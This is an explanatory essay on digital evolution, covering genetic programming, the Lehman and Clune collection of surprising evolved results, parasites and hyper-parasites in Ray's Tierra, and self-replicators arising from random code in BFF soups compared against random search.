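# Unexpected results in digital evolution and what they show about self-improving systems

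## What is digital evolution, and when is its result unexpected?

Digital evolution is the copying, variation and selection of programs or other data inside a computer. The computer copies some members of a population with small errors and discards the rest, and after enough rounds the population can contain things that nobody wrote. Engineers use digital evolution to search for designs, and biologists use it to study evolution in a setting easier to control than a living population. Both have repeatedly gotten results they did not plan, such as code that depends on other code to copy itself, or solutions that earn a perfect score without doing the task. In newer systems a language model proposes the changes, and in some of them a program modifies itself. Anyone who runs such a system has a practical reason to ask how much of the outcome they could have predicted.

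*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's formulation that evolution happens wherever replication, variation and differences in fitness occur together. Evolution therefore does not need DNA and can happen in a computer. There, replication means copying a block of data, the genome, from one place in memory to another. Variation comes from random changes to the copy. Selection is whatever makes some genomes leave more copies than others. Without variation, the population can only fill up with copies of its best founding member. Without selection, the genomes drift at random. If every round started from fresh random genomes instead of copies, the procedure would be random search. This makes random search a useful baseline, because a result it finds just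 as quickly cannot be credited to evolution.

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed, piece by piece and without a computer, a self-reproducing pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician, tried to get replicators without designing them, using an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, describe his rules and replicate his experiments. His world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. At every step a number copied itself as many cells away as its own value, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If the copy landed where another number had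 been one step earlier, the first number was copied again, at a distance set by that other number, so some numbers could multiply only when other numbers were present. If two copies landed in the same cell, a collision rule determined the result, for example by replacing them with their sum or deleting both. Groups of numbers that copied one another formed and spread, and so did parasites, which could multiply only in the presence of a host. The evolution did not stay open-ended when the whole row had one rule, but it lasted longer when different patches of the row had different rules.

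### The evolutionary loop

Most later work with a practical aim uses some version of the following loop.

1. Fill a population with random genomes.
2. Score each one with a fitness function, the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a number. The program or test set that computes the score is the evaluator.
3. Choose parents, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Make children from them by mutation (a random change to a copy of one parent) and by crossover (joining part of one parent to part of another).
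5. Put the children in place of the old population and go back to step 2, until a score is good enough or the budget of generations runs out.

In a simple example, the genome is a string of six binary digits, and its score is the number of ones. The population has four members, and the two with the highest scores in each generation become the parents of the next.

| Generation | Genomes, with scores | Mean score |
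|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110010 (3), 001101 (3), 010000 (1), 000100 (1) | 2 |
| 1 | 110101 (4), 001010 (2), 110110 (4), 000101 (2) | 3 |
| 2 | 110100 (3), 110111 (5), 111101 (5), 010110 (3) | 4 |

In generation 0 the parents are 110010 and 001101. Cutting both after the third digit and swapping the ends gives 110101, which scores 4, and 001010, which scores 2. A mutation in the fourth digit of the first parent gives 110110, a gain of one, and a mutation in the third digit of the second parent gives 000101, a loss of one. The next round works the same way, with the cut after the fifth digit. In generation 3, joining the first half of 111101 to the second half of 110111 makes 111111, the best possible string. Half of the mutations lowered the score, and selection removed their effects. The evaluator only counted ones, and no step used any knowledge of how to build the answer.

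Always breeding from the two best is stricter than usual practice. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes tournament selection as the most common method when the genomes are programs. The computer draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them as a parent. Because only rank matters, not the size of the lead, a single outstanding candidate cannot fill the next generation with its children and destroy the variety that later crossovers need. Average candidates still have some chance of breeding.

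### When the genome is a program

Genetic programming is the version of the loop in which the genome is itself a computer program. *Genetic Programming, Live* (Reid, 2026), a demonstration for general readers, describes the method as breeding the program rather than its settings. The program is usually represented as a tree. In the expression x + 3y, for example, the plus sign is at the top, with x on one branch and the product of 3 and y on the other. Crossover replaces a random branch of one tree with a random branch from another, so a child can be larger or smaller than both parents. The experimenter chooses the building blocks in advance, but not the size or shape of the program. To score a program, the computer has to run it, usually many times on different inputs.

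Poli and colleagues work through a miniature run whose goal is an expression equal to x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The evaluator computes a candidate's value at 21 evenly spaced points and adds up the absolute errors, so a lower score is better and zero is perfect. Four random programs make up the first generation:

- x + 1, with an error of 7.7
- x² + 1, with an error of 11.0
- the constant 2, with an error of 17.98
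- x, with an error of 28.7

The first program passes unchanged into the next generation. A mutation replaces the constant 2 with x divided by x, which equals 1, and the program's error falls to 11.0. One crossover produces nothing better than x. The other takes x·x + 1 and replaces one x with x + 1. The resulting program, (x + 1)·x + 1, simplifies to x² + x + 1 and has zero error. Poli and colleagues designed the example to finish in one generation. They recommend populations of at least 500, and most runs last between ten and fifty generations and may still fail.

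Even in this simple case, the score doesn't fully capture the goal, which covers every x between −1 and 1, because the evaluator checks only 21 values. Adding the product of the 21 factors (x − p), one for each test point p, to x² + x + 1 gives an expression that has zero error at every test point but is wrong at all the points between. Random search or evolution would hardly ever find this formula, since it is long and a short correct one is available. But selection depends only on the score, so if the wrong formula had been easier to reach, nothing in the loop would have penalized it.

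### Breeding and survival

A fitness function makes digital evolution resemble animal breeding. A horse breeder chooses which horses to pair based on the traits the breeder wants. Similarly, someone who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, and breed from the highest-scoring controllers. Lehman and colleagues describe this as the usual approach in engineering.

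The other mode has no score. Its programs are self-replicators, which produce working copies of themselves when run. They compete for limited memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves before being overwritten or deleted leave descendants. Selection amounts to survival, as in an ecosystem. The experimenter still shapes the outcome by choosing the instruction set, the error rate and the rule for deleting programs, but does not specify what the programs should become.

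An experimenter who writes a fitness function has a purpose in mind, and a result can satisfy the function without achieving that purpose. When survival alone decides what reproduces, there is no such purpose, so a result can be unexpected only in the sense that someone predicted otherwise. Some experiments combine the two kinds of selection. Barricelli, for example, later had pairs of his number-groups play a board game when they competed for the same location, with the numbers in each group encoding its strategy. The winner reproduced, and play improved over the generations. Ashford and colleagues think this was probably the first experiment in evolutionary computation.

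### What makes a result unexpected

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They add that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. A result is therefore unexpected only to a particular person at a particular time. Early users of genetic programming were astonished to see their programs grow from generation to generation, filling with code that could be removed without effect, a phenomenon called bloat. Programs still bloat, but practitioners have learned to expect it. By 2008 Poli and colleagues could describe a cap on program size or depth as common practice, and Reid's demonstration has a slider that penalises every extra node.

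A list of unambiguous instructions can surprise the person who wrote it. Lehman and colleagues point to a result, which goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The modern form of the argument starts by supposing that some method can correctly tell whether any given program will ever stop. One could then write a program that applies the method to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The method would be wrong about that program, so no such method exists.

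This excludes a method that works for every program, but it leaves room for very good predictions about particular ones. Anybody can name the end point of the six-digit example before it starts. An evolutionary run always stops if it has a fixed number of generations and an evaluator that cuts off programs that take too long, and repeating it with the same random numbers gives the same result. But the experimenter has no general shortcut to that result. Fifty generations of 500 programs, each tested on 21 points, require 525,000 program executions, which is easy for a computer but impractical by hand. Most surprise in digital evolution probably comes from this practical limit. People base their expectations on the goal and the handful of solutions they can picture, while the computer applies the rules as written to hundreds of thousands of cases.

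Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable something was once one knows it happened, makes it hard to judge afterwards whether a result was surprising. Many of the results look obvious once explained, so Lehman and colleagues ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway. That seems fair, but a memory of having been surprised is still weaker evidence than a forecast written down before the run. Lehman and colleagues also report that seasoned researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will produce, though even they sometimes get comical results from their first trials in a new simulation. Some results that surprise a newcomer are therefore predictable to somebody with experience of similar systems.

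### The collection of anecdotes and its limits

Much of the evidence on unexpected results comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. Lehman and colleagues write that most of these stories had previously travelled by word of mouth. Journals expect a paper to report the final, successful experiment, and a run that exploited a bug usually had no bearing on the question under study, so researchers fixed the bug and moved on. To recover the stories, the collection's organisers sent an open call to the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They selected 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, and made the contributors of those anecdotes co-authors. The journal *Artificial Life* published the final version two years after the preprint.

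After reading the anecdotes, the organisers sorted them into four rough classes. In the first, misspecified fitness, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. In the second, unintended debugging, the evolved solution depended on a software or hardware fault that nobody had noticed. The third class covers solutions better than the experimenter thought evolution would produce, and the fourth covers results that resemble something in living nature, although the digital system differed from biology in almost every detail. The first two classes are easier to foresee than the third because they involve a flaw in the set-up that a suspicious colleague might have found before the run. In the third, the set-up could be sound and only the experimenter's forecast wrong.

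The collection is strong evidence that digital evolution can produce unexpected results. The accounts are first-hand, and the organisers say they were fact-checked. A single sound case is enough to refute the idea that an evolving program can only return what its author had already thought of. The cases also span robots, circuits, art and self-replicating code, so the surprises are unlikely to stem from one badly built system.

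The collection of stories by Lehman and colleagues cannot show how often surprises occur. Nobody counted the runs that ended as planned, and the organisers asked for surprising stories and kept the best. Co-authorship gave people a further reason to send in a striking story. The ordinary literature can't provide a rate either, because it contains too few of these stories, which publishing habits kept out of print. Lehman and colleagues accept this limit when they propose a survey of practitioners as future work, yet they conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". They may well be right, and the shared impression of several dozen people who run these experiments for a living is some evidence, but those people chose to answer a call for surprises.

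### Improving a product and improving the improver

A self-improving system makes changes that affect its own ability to make further improvements. The six-digit example is not such a system, because its strings got better while the procedure for making new strings (the mutation, the crossover, the choice of parents) stayed the same. The procedure also stays the same when evolution designs a table or a robot's gait. If the mutation rate were part of the genome, or if the candidates were programs that write other programs, a change could alter how good the next changes are likely to be.

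Small differences of this kind add up. An improver that adds one point per round has added 50 points after 50 rounds. If it starts with a gain of one point and each later gain is 10 per cent larger than the one before, the total is about 1,164. If each later gain is 10 per cent smaller, the total never reaches 10. All three systems look nearly alike after two or three rounds. The definition allows gains to grow or shrink, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given system speeds up or stalls.

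In some early examples from digital evolution, the process reduced its own capacity to improve. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the mutation rate could itself evolve. The rate dropped until mutation stopped altogether, contrary to the conventional view that letting it evolve would improve results. Most mutations do harm, so a lineage that mutates less has healthier offspring in the short run, and selection favours it, even though it can never adapt again once mutation stops. Bloat, the build-up of code that does nothing, has a similar cause. Random changes to a bloated program usually land in the useless code, so its offspring work as well as it did. Bloated programs therefore spread, and the population then needs far more generations to improve, because so few changes alter what a program does. At least for the mutation rate, the problem disappeared when selection did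 not require short-term gains in fitness.

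## What evolved among self-copying programs that were given no goal?

A. K. Dewdney introduced the programming game Core War in his *Scientific American* column in 1984. Each player writes a short program, and a simulator loads the programs into one shared memory and runs them in turns. A player wins when the opponent's program crashes. The simplest program in the game's language, Redcode, is a single instruction that copies itself to the next memory address, where it runs and copies itself again. Longer programs search the memory for the opponent or write instructions there to stop it. The programs don't mutate, so new strategies come only from the people, and recently the language models, that write them.

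Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), in *Core-Evolution*, turned the game into an evolution experiment by making the copying unreliable. Their simulator, VENUS, had no fitness function. It was a ring of 3,584 memory addresses, each holding one Redcode instruction. Up to 220 pointers travelled around the ring, and an instruction ran when a pointer reached it. Whenever one instruction copied another, there was a small chance that a random instruction was written instead of the copy. New pointers also appeared at random, which kept the system from stopping.

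Rasmussen and colleagues started some runs with a hand-written self-replicator eight instructions long. It stopped copying itself if any one instruction changed or if a stray pointer began to run in the middle of it. Programs from Core War tournaments died out as well. Nothing protected a program's memory, so two programs that met changed each other's code, which the group likened to sex.

Many of the broken replicators still contained a small loop that copied one instruction repeatedly, which changed the contents of the ring. In one run, 2,859 of the 3,584 addresses ended up with the same comparison instruction. In another, two instructions filled more than a third of the ring. One copied instructions to new addresses and the other created new pointers, so together they kept the mixture growing and active. Further mutations hardly disturbed the mixture, but it had no fixed sequence to pass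 on and never made a true copy of itself.

Christoph Adami, a physicist who later built his own system of evolving programs, calls the fate of the VENUS programs "digital carnage" in a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today. Rasmussen and colleagues were more positive, calling the mixtures cooperative programs and comparing them to chemical networks that might have preceded life. The accounts are compatible, since whole programs died while a mixture of instructions persisted. In 1990 the group published a journal paper on this work under the name Coreworld. They also found that some settings led to the same end state whatever the memory contained at the start, while under others small initial differences determined which instructions took over.

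### The rules of Tierra

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ecologist Thomas Ray of the University of Delaware describes a system he called Tierra, which kept the shared memory but removed much of this fragility. Tierra is a simulated computer with its own machine language. Its programs are only data to the real computer, so they cannot spread outside Tierra as viruses.

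The shared memory held about 60,000 instructions. Every program had its own simulated processor, with a pointer to its next instruction and a few registers, which hold numbers such as an address or a length. Tierra gave each program in turn a small slice of processor time, the resource they competed for. The experimenter decided how the slice depended on a program's length. Equal slices favour short programs, which need fewer steps to copy themselves. Making slices proportional to length removes that advantage without favouring long programs.

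When programs occupied about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began to kill them, starting at the top of a second queue. New programs joined this queue at the bottom and moved up as those above them died. A program that caused an error moved up a place, and one that correctly carried out either of two error-prone instructions moved down, so faulty programs tended to die sooner. The reaper freed a dead program's memory but left its code there until another program wrote over it.

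Tierra also had write protection, which VENUS lacked. A program could write only to its own block of memory and to one more block it had requested for its offspring, but it could read and even run any other program's code.

Jumps in Tierra work by matching patterns. In most machine languages, a jump contains a numerical address, so it goes to the wrong place if the code it refers to moves. Tierra has two instructions, 0 and 1, that do nothing when they run. A row of them serves as a label, which Ray calls a template. A jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, if there is one within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions. Because no instruction contains a number, the language has only 32 instructions. Redcode has about 100 billion by Ray's count, which treats every combination of an instruction and its numbers as a separate instruction.

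Tierra introduced errors in three ways. It flipped a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flipped a bit in about one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. And it occasionally made an instruction give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one. Once parasites had evolved, their sloppy copying also mixed code from different programs, which was enough to keep evolution going without the other errors.

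Ray wrote the first program by hand, originally to debug the simulator. This ancestor is 80 instructions long, 48 of which only form labels. It finds the labels at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a memory block of that length. It then calls its copying routine and executes a divide instruction, which gives the new copy its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, about 375 programs fill the memory and the reaper starts removing programs.

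### How a parasite copies itself

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, and a one-bit change can produce them. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the label 1100. Flipping the third bit turns this into 1110, the label that marks the end of the program. The mutated program therefore measures its length as 45, and its offspring contain only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine. Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone, but it can reproduce among ancestors.

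1. It finds the labels at its beginning and at its new end, and stores its own address and its length, 45, in its processor's registers.
2. It requests a block of 45 instructions and stores the address of that block too.
3. It calls the copying routine, which means that Tierra searches for the label 1100. The parasite has no such label, so the search continues into a neighbouring host, and the parasite's pointer jumps into the host's code.
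4. The host's routine copies instructions from one address to another until a counter reaches zero. It takes the addresses and the counter from the registers of whichever processor is running it. Here those are the parasite's registers, so the routine copies the parasite.
5. A return instruction at the end of the routine sends the pointer back to the parasite, which then divides.

The parasite runs the host's copying code on its own processor, so the host loses no processor time, and write protection keeps the host's code intact. The parasite harms the host by competing with it, helped by having only 45 instructions to copy. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, so their calls fail and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover. When Ray switched mutation off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators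 and prey.

Parasites also kept the population more varied. Ray mixed self-replicators of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with one added type of parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

### Resistance, capture and copying in groups

Programs of 79 instructions, one fewer than the ancestor, often dominated the memory for long periods. Some of them resisted parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs, it made a few copies and then died out, whereas among ancestors it persisted indefinitely. Ray does not explain how the resistance worked. A 51-instruction parasite eventually overcame the resistance. It was the only one of fifteen variants of that length to succeed when Ray tested them against a resistant host.

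Hyper-parasites resisted parasites, took over their processors and drove them to extinction. These programs can copy themselves without help, and the one that Ray describes has 80 instructions and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite calls the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine doesn't return but jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction code. After every copy, this code measures the hyper-parasite again and puts its address and length in the registers of the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. The University of Delaware Messenger compared this theft of processor time to a neighbour rewiring your electric lines to the house next door while you go on paying.

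The remaining programs were closely related, and 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only beside similar programs soon dominated. To start copying again, such a program jumped to a label at the end of its code instead of the beginning. The jump landed in the tail of the neighbour just before it in memory, and execution continued into the program's own first instructions. Ray thinks this arrangement spread because it allowed labels of three instructions instead of four, which made the programs shorter. But the instruction pointer then had to cross the boundary between two programs. A 27-instruction program on that boundary took over the pointer and loaded its own address and length, so the neighbour's processor copied the 27-instruction program instead. The sequence from the ancestor to these cheaters took about a billion steps.

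### Faster copying

Self-replicators also became more efficient. Under selection for short programs, the shortest to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In runs that differed only in their random numbers, programs stopped shrinking at different lengths, such as 27 or 30 instructions, and running them for longer did not make them shorter.

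A run of fifteen billion steps produced loop unrolling, a technique that human programmers also use. Each pass of the ancestor's loop copied one instruction and also spent steps checking whether the copying was finished and jumping back to the top. The evolved program copied three instructions per pass, so it checked and jumped a third as often. It needed six steps to copy each instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten.

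The same program had also doubled its share of processor time. In that run, each program received time in proportion to the memory it occupied, a rule meant to avoid favoring either short or long programs. The program's code was 36 instructions long, but it requested memory for 72. Its loop counted down by two for every instruction copied, so it still stopped after 36. Tierra had no fitness function to misspecify, but its rule for allocating processor time rewarded this program for requesting memory it didn't need.

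Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, reports eight runs that started from another ancestor, which was 82 instructions long and used a different instruction set. The table shows the final program from each run. The number of steps needed to copy a whole program is its length multiplied by the steps per instruction copied.

| Length | Instructions copied per pass | Steps per instruction copied | Steps for a whole copy |
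|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
| 23 | 1 | 5.04 | 116 |
| 23 | 1 | 5.09 | 117 |
| 26 | 1 | 5.19 | 135 |

Loop unrolling evolved in four of the eight runs. Ray suggests that the runs with longer final programs did not get stuck at a poor solution, because those programs spend fewer steps on each instruction. But the 43-instruction program, the most efficient by that measure, takes the longest of the eight to make a whole copy. If every program gets an equal share of processor time, success depends on the time to make a whole copy, and that run probably did get stuck.

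When programs received time slices proportional to their length, they sometimes grew longer. They stayed between 80 and 90 instructions long for anywhere from 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million. Ray (1991) reports in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that two populations died out after growing longer still, and that the last programs to replicate had sterile offspring. Average length had increased tenfold while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, so probably almost no program could still copy itself accurately.

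### What the design supplied

Much of this depended on decisions Ray made before the first run. This kind of parasite could exist only because programs were able to run each other's code. The label for the copying routine also happened to differ by only one bit from the label for the end of the program.

A rough calculation shows how soon the first parasite could be expected. Copying errors hit one instruction in 1,000 to 2,500, and each instruction has five bits, so a particular bit flips about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. At a little over 800 steps per copy, that is once every four to ten million steps. Background errors and other routes to parasitism shorten the wait, consistent with the few million steps Ray observed. Someone who had checked the ancestor's code for ways a parasite could arise could have predicted the parasite and roughly when it would appear. The later stages would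 have been much harder to predict, because each depended on what was already in memory. For example, capturing a parasite's processor brings no benefit until there are parasites.

The ancestor had no code for dealing with other programs, and nobody wrote any later. Ray argues that the relations between programs were new by Peter Cariani's definition, under which something new has emerged when the observer's model no longer describes the system. At first, a program did well by copying itself quickly. Once parasites existed, resisting them mattered too, though Tierra had no rules about parasites. Ray also cites a run in which programs lost the label at their end. They instead used a label to mark their middle, which the ancestor did not do. They subtracted the address of their beginning from the address of this label to get half their length, then doubled the result.

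Ray knew that his training affected his descriptions. He writes that biologists will tend to see familiar things in such a system, and that "what we see is what we know". "Social" overstates the behaviour of a program whose jump lands in its neighbour's tail, but anyone can check the mechanisms in the code, whatever they are called. Ray's conclusion that it is "rather easy to create life" is weaker. He drew it because his first ancestor and first instruction set worked, but one success cannot show how many other designs would have worked, and the hand-written replicators in VENUS did not last.

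### The dispute over novelty

Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2013) argue in *Tierra: The Character of Adaptation* that very few of Tierra's adaptations produced new information, and that most came from removing or rearranging pieces a program already had. They conclude that Tierra could not have reached its stated goal, a growth in diversity and complexity like the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared in a geologically short time. One of the three later repeated the argument in *Science and Culture Today*, listing deletions, duplications, very small edits, and changes to parts of the code that resemble the regulatory regions of DNA.

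William Dembski was at the Discovery Institute, the best-known organisation promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of an intelligent cause. Robert Marks was at Baylor University. Their chapter appeared in Marks, Behe and colleagues (2013), *Biological Information*, a volume whose contributors all question the standard evolutionary account. The introduction acknowledges that most scientists accept this account. Dembski's and Marks's affiliations explain their interest in the subject but do not show whether they describe Tierra's code correctly.

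The programs evolved largely by losing or repeating code that their ancestor already had. The first parasite came from one flipped bit and the loss of 35 instructions. The most compact replicators resulted mostly from cutting instructions, and an unrolled loop repeats the ancestor's steps.

Ray's account came out long before the criticism, but it contains material for a reply. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes what a program does. For example, the flipped bit that led to the first parasite created a dependence between two programs where none had existed. Ray also presents the unrolled loop as a real increase in complexity, since a more intricate method fits into less than half the ancestor's length and needs all its parts to work. That example would be stronger if he had examined the run in detail and reported the intermediate steps.

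Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Tierra produced few long stretches of working code without a precursor in the ancestor, but it did produce several ways of reproducing that the ancestor lacked and that nobody had written. Ewert, Dembski and Marks themselves say that adaptation in Tierra resembles adaptation in the biological world, so their objection is more general. They question whether deletions, duplications and small edits can add up to something complex, and testing that requires a record of every step.

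Adami and an article in Science and Culture Today that quotes him agree that Tierra eventually stopped producing novelty. Adami thinks its world was too simple to offer the programs anything more to use. The article argues that the programs could have interacted in many other ways, and that a later version running across a network of computers ended the same way. It takes this as evidence that Darwinian processes are insufficient and that the simulations "point to design". But a run could stall because of the memory size, the instruction set, the error rate or the lack of anything useful to do besides copying, and the article tests none of these separately.

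## Can self-copying programs arise from random code?

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, so Tierra shows what can happen after self-replication begins but not how it begins. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random bytes, with no fitness function. Self-replicators appeared in several programming languages, and the team concluded that they arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. In 2026 members of the same team compared this process with random search and gave up part of that explanation.

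### The BFF soup

Most of the 2024 experiments use BFF, a family of languages derived from Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. A BFF program is a tape of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing when executed. Two markers, called heads, show where on the tape the program can read or write. Because instructions and data share one tape, a running program can change its own code.

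| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move head 0 one place left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move head 1 one place left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Subtract one from, or add one to, the byte under head 0 |
| `.` | Copy the byte under head 0 to the place under head 1 |
| `,` | Copy the byte under head 1 to the place under head 0 |
| `[` | If the byte under head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
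| `]` | If the byte under head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

The soup contains 131,072 tapes (2 to the power of 17), and every byte is random at the start. Each epoch has four steps.

1. The computer puts the tapes into random pairs.
2. It joins the two tapes of each pair end to end, which gives a tape of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined tape from the first byte until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters.
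4. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

The standard runs also include random mutation at a rate of 0.024 per cent. The number of tapes never changes, so a program can multiply only by overwriting other programs.

### How a BFF program copies itself

One replicator from these soups begins with `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse order, `]-]>.{[[`. The bytes in between do nothing. When this program is the first of a pair, it runs as follows.

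1. Both heads start at the first byte of the joined tape. The instruction `{` moves head 1 one place to the left, which takes it round to the last byte of the partner's tape.
2. The instruction `.` copies the program's first byte to that place.
3. The instruction `>` moves head 0 on to the program's second byte.
4. The instruction `]` checks the byte under head 0. If it is not zero, the program jumps back and repeats the loop, this time copying the second byte to the last place but one.

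After 64 passes, the partner's tape holds the program in reverse. The reversed copy also works because the working parts read the same in both directions. When a zero ends the inner loop, the minus sign changes the zero to another value and the outer bracket restarts the loop, so the program keeps going.

A single new replicator is safe only when it comes first. It comes second in about half of its interactions, when the other program runs and may destroy it.

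To find out where replicators come from, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave every byte a label recording when and where it had entered the soup. When a byte was copied, so was its label. In one run, the first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355, but it could not copy past a zero. The group calls the period that followed "zero-poisoning". A new family of replicators then took over. The soup started with about eight million different labels. Without a takeover, that number falls slowly to about three million, but a takeover makes it drop abruptly because most bytes are then copies of a few originals.

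### Measuring a takeover

Finding replicators by inspection is difficult. A program may copy only part of itself, or put the copy in a slightly different position, or need several other programs to complete a cycle. The 2024 paper therefore measures the soup as a whole, using a quantity called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

Here n is the number of bytes in the soup. H is the Shannon entropy per byte, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs. It is the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all values, where pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the entire soup. No method can compute K for every string, so the group approximated K by the size of the soup after compression with brotli, a standard compression program.

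Three soups show how the measure works:

- In a random soup, all 256 values are equally common, so H is 8 bits. Random bytes do not compress, so K/n is also about 8, and the difference is close to 0.
- If every tape is a copy of one tape with 64 different byte values, H is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The compressor needs to store that tape only once, so K/n is close to 0 and the difference is close to 6.
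- If every byte is zero, both terms are close to 0, and so is the difference.

High-order entropy is therefore high when the same sequences recur throughout the soup, but one byte value becoming common is not enough to make it high. The measure cannot detect a replicator that disappears before it spreads.

### Results from the soups

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 soups under each of four conditions.

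| Condition | Epochs | Soups with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random tapes with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random tapes with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| The same, with one working replicator planted | 128 | 22% |
| Random tapes, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs were meant to catch replicators already in the random starting soup, since 128 epochs is long enough for one to take over. Only three of the 1,000 soups changed. The planted replicator took over in about a fifth of the soups where it was placed, so some replicators in the unplanted soups may have died out undetected. If they survived as often as the planted one, about 14 soups in 1,000 (0.003 divided by 0.22) had a replicator at the start or soon after. That is far below the 400 in which replicators eventually took over, so most of those replicators must have appeared later.

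Mutation was not necessary either. Higher mutation rates generally made takeovers happen sooner, but takeovers were about as common in soups without mutation as in the standard ones. Without mutation, new code came only from programs rewriting themselves and their partners. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the replicators arose mostly from self-modification and interaction, rather than from the random start or mutation.

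These experiments show that interaction can produce replicators, but not that it is a good way to find them. Over 16,000 epochs, a soup of 131,072 tapes has about two billion chances to contain a replicator, and a process that just drew random tapes might succeed as often.

### Random search as a baseline

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *BFF* with a detector for single tapes. The detector runs a tape in front of a partner made of random bytes. It then takes whatever is in the partner's place, puts it in front of new random bytes and runs it again, for five runs in all. It repeats this chain nine times and counts how many of the 64 bytes come out the same in at least three chains. A tape counts as a replicator if it scores 48 or more, though any threshold from about 20 upwards gives similar results.

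With this detector, the group could time a replicator's first appearance instead of its takeover. Each interaction in the ordinary BFF process counts as two tests because it can change two tapes. For comparison, the group replaced the interactions with random draws of whole tapes. The ratios below are calculated from the averages in the second column.

| Source of new tapes | Tapes tested before the first replicator | Speed relative to BFF |
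|---|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5,000,000 | 1 |
| All byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 | 0.17 |
| Byte frequencies measured in BFF soups shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 | 2.9 |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 | 11 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 | 53 |

Knierim and colleagues describe the last method as roughly 25 times more efficient than BFF. That figure is consistent with the 2.5 million interactions but not with the five million tapes.

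Byte frequencies have a large effect because they determine how many instructions a random tape contains. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, so a random tape of 64 bytes contains two or three on average, too few for a copying loop. If half of the bytes are instructions, it contains 32. The value 64 also helps. In the version of BFF that Knierim and colleagues mainly used, bytes on the tape can set the heads' starting positions. Heads that start 64 places apart are at the same point in the two tapes, so the copy lands in the right place.

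This comparison favours random search in two ways. First, the tuned frequencies depend on knowledge that the soup lacks. Drawing half of the bytes from the instructions requires only a list of them, but adding the value 64 requires some understanding of how replicators work, and the frequencies measured in BFF soups rely on what those soups had already produced. Second, each random draw creates a whole new tape, whereas an interaction before a takeover changes only one or two per cent of the bytes.

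Knierim and colleagues limited the size of each change by mutating one or two per cent of the bytes at a time. With all byte values equally likely, this random walk needed between 200 million and 440 million tapes, or 40 to 88 times as many as BFF. When half the bytes were instructions, it needed 2.1 to 4.1 million, slightly fewer than BFF, and with the value 64 added it needed 0.5 to 1 million. So random mutation in steps of this size beats interaction only if somebody has chosen suitable byte frequencies, and the group's claim is about "distributionally tuned" mutation. The result is still enough to reject the idea that interaction in BFF is an unusually powerful search, because random mutation with a simple choice of byte frequencies does better.

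A completely random soup is unlikely to contain a replicator, but the chance is not negligible. If one random tape in 29 million replicates, a soup of 131,072 tapes would contain about 0.0045 replicators on average, so about one new soup in 220 would have one. If every epoch replaced the whole soup with new random tapes, the first replicator would appear after about 220 epochs on average, early in a run of 16,000.

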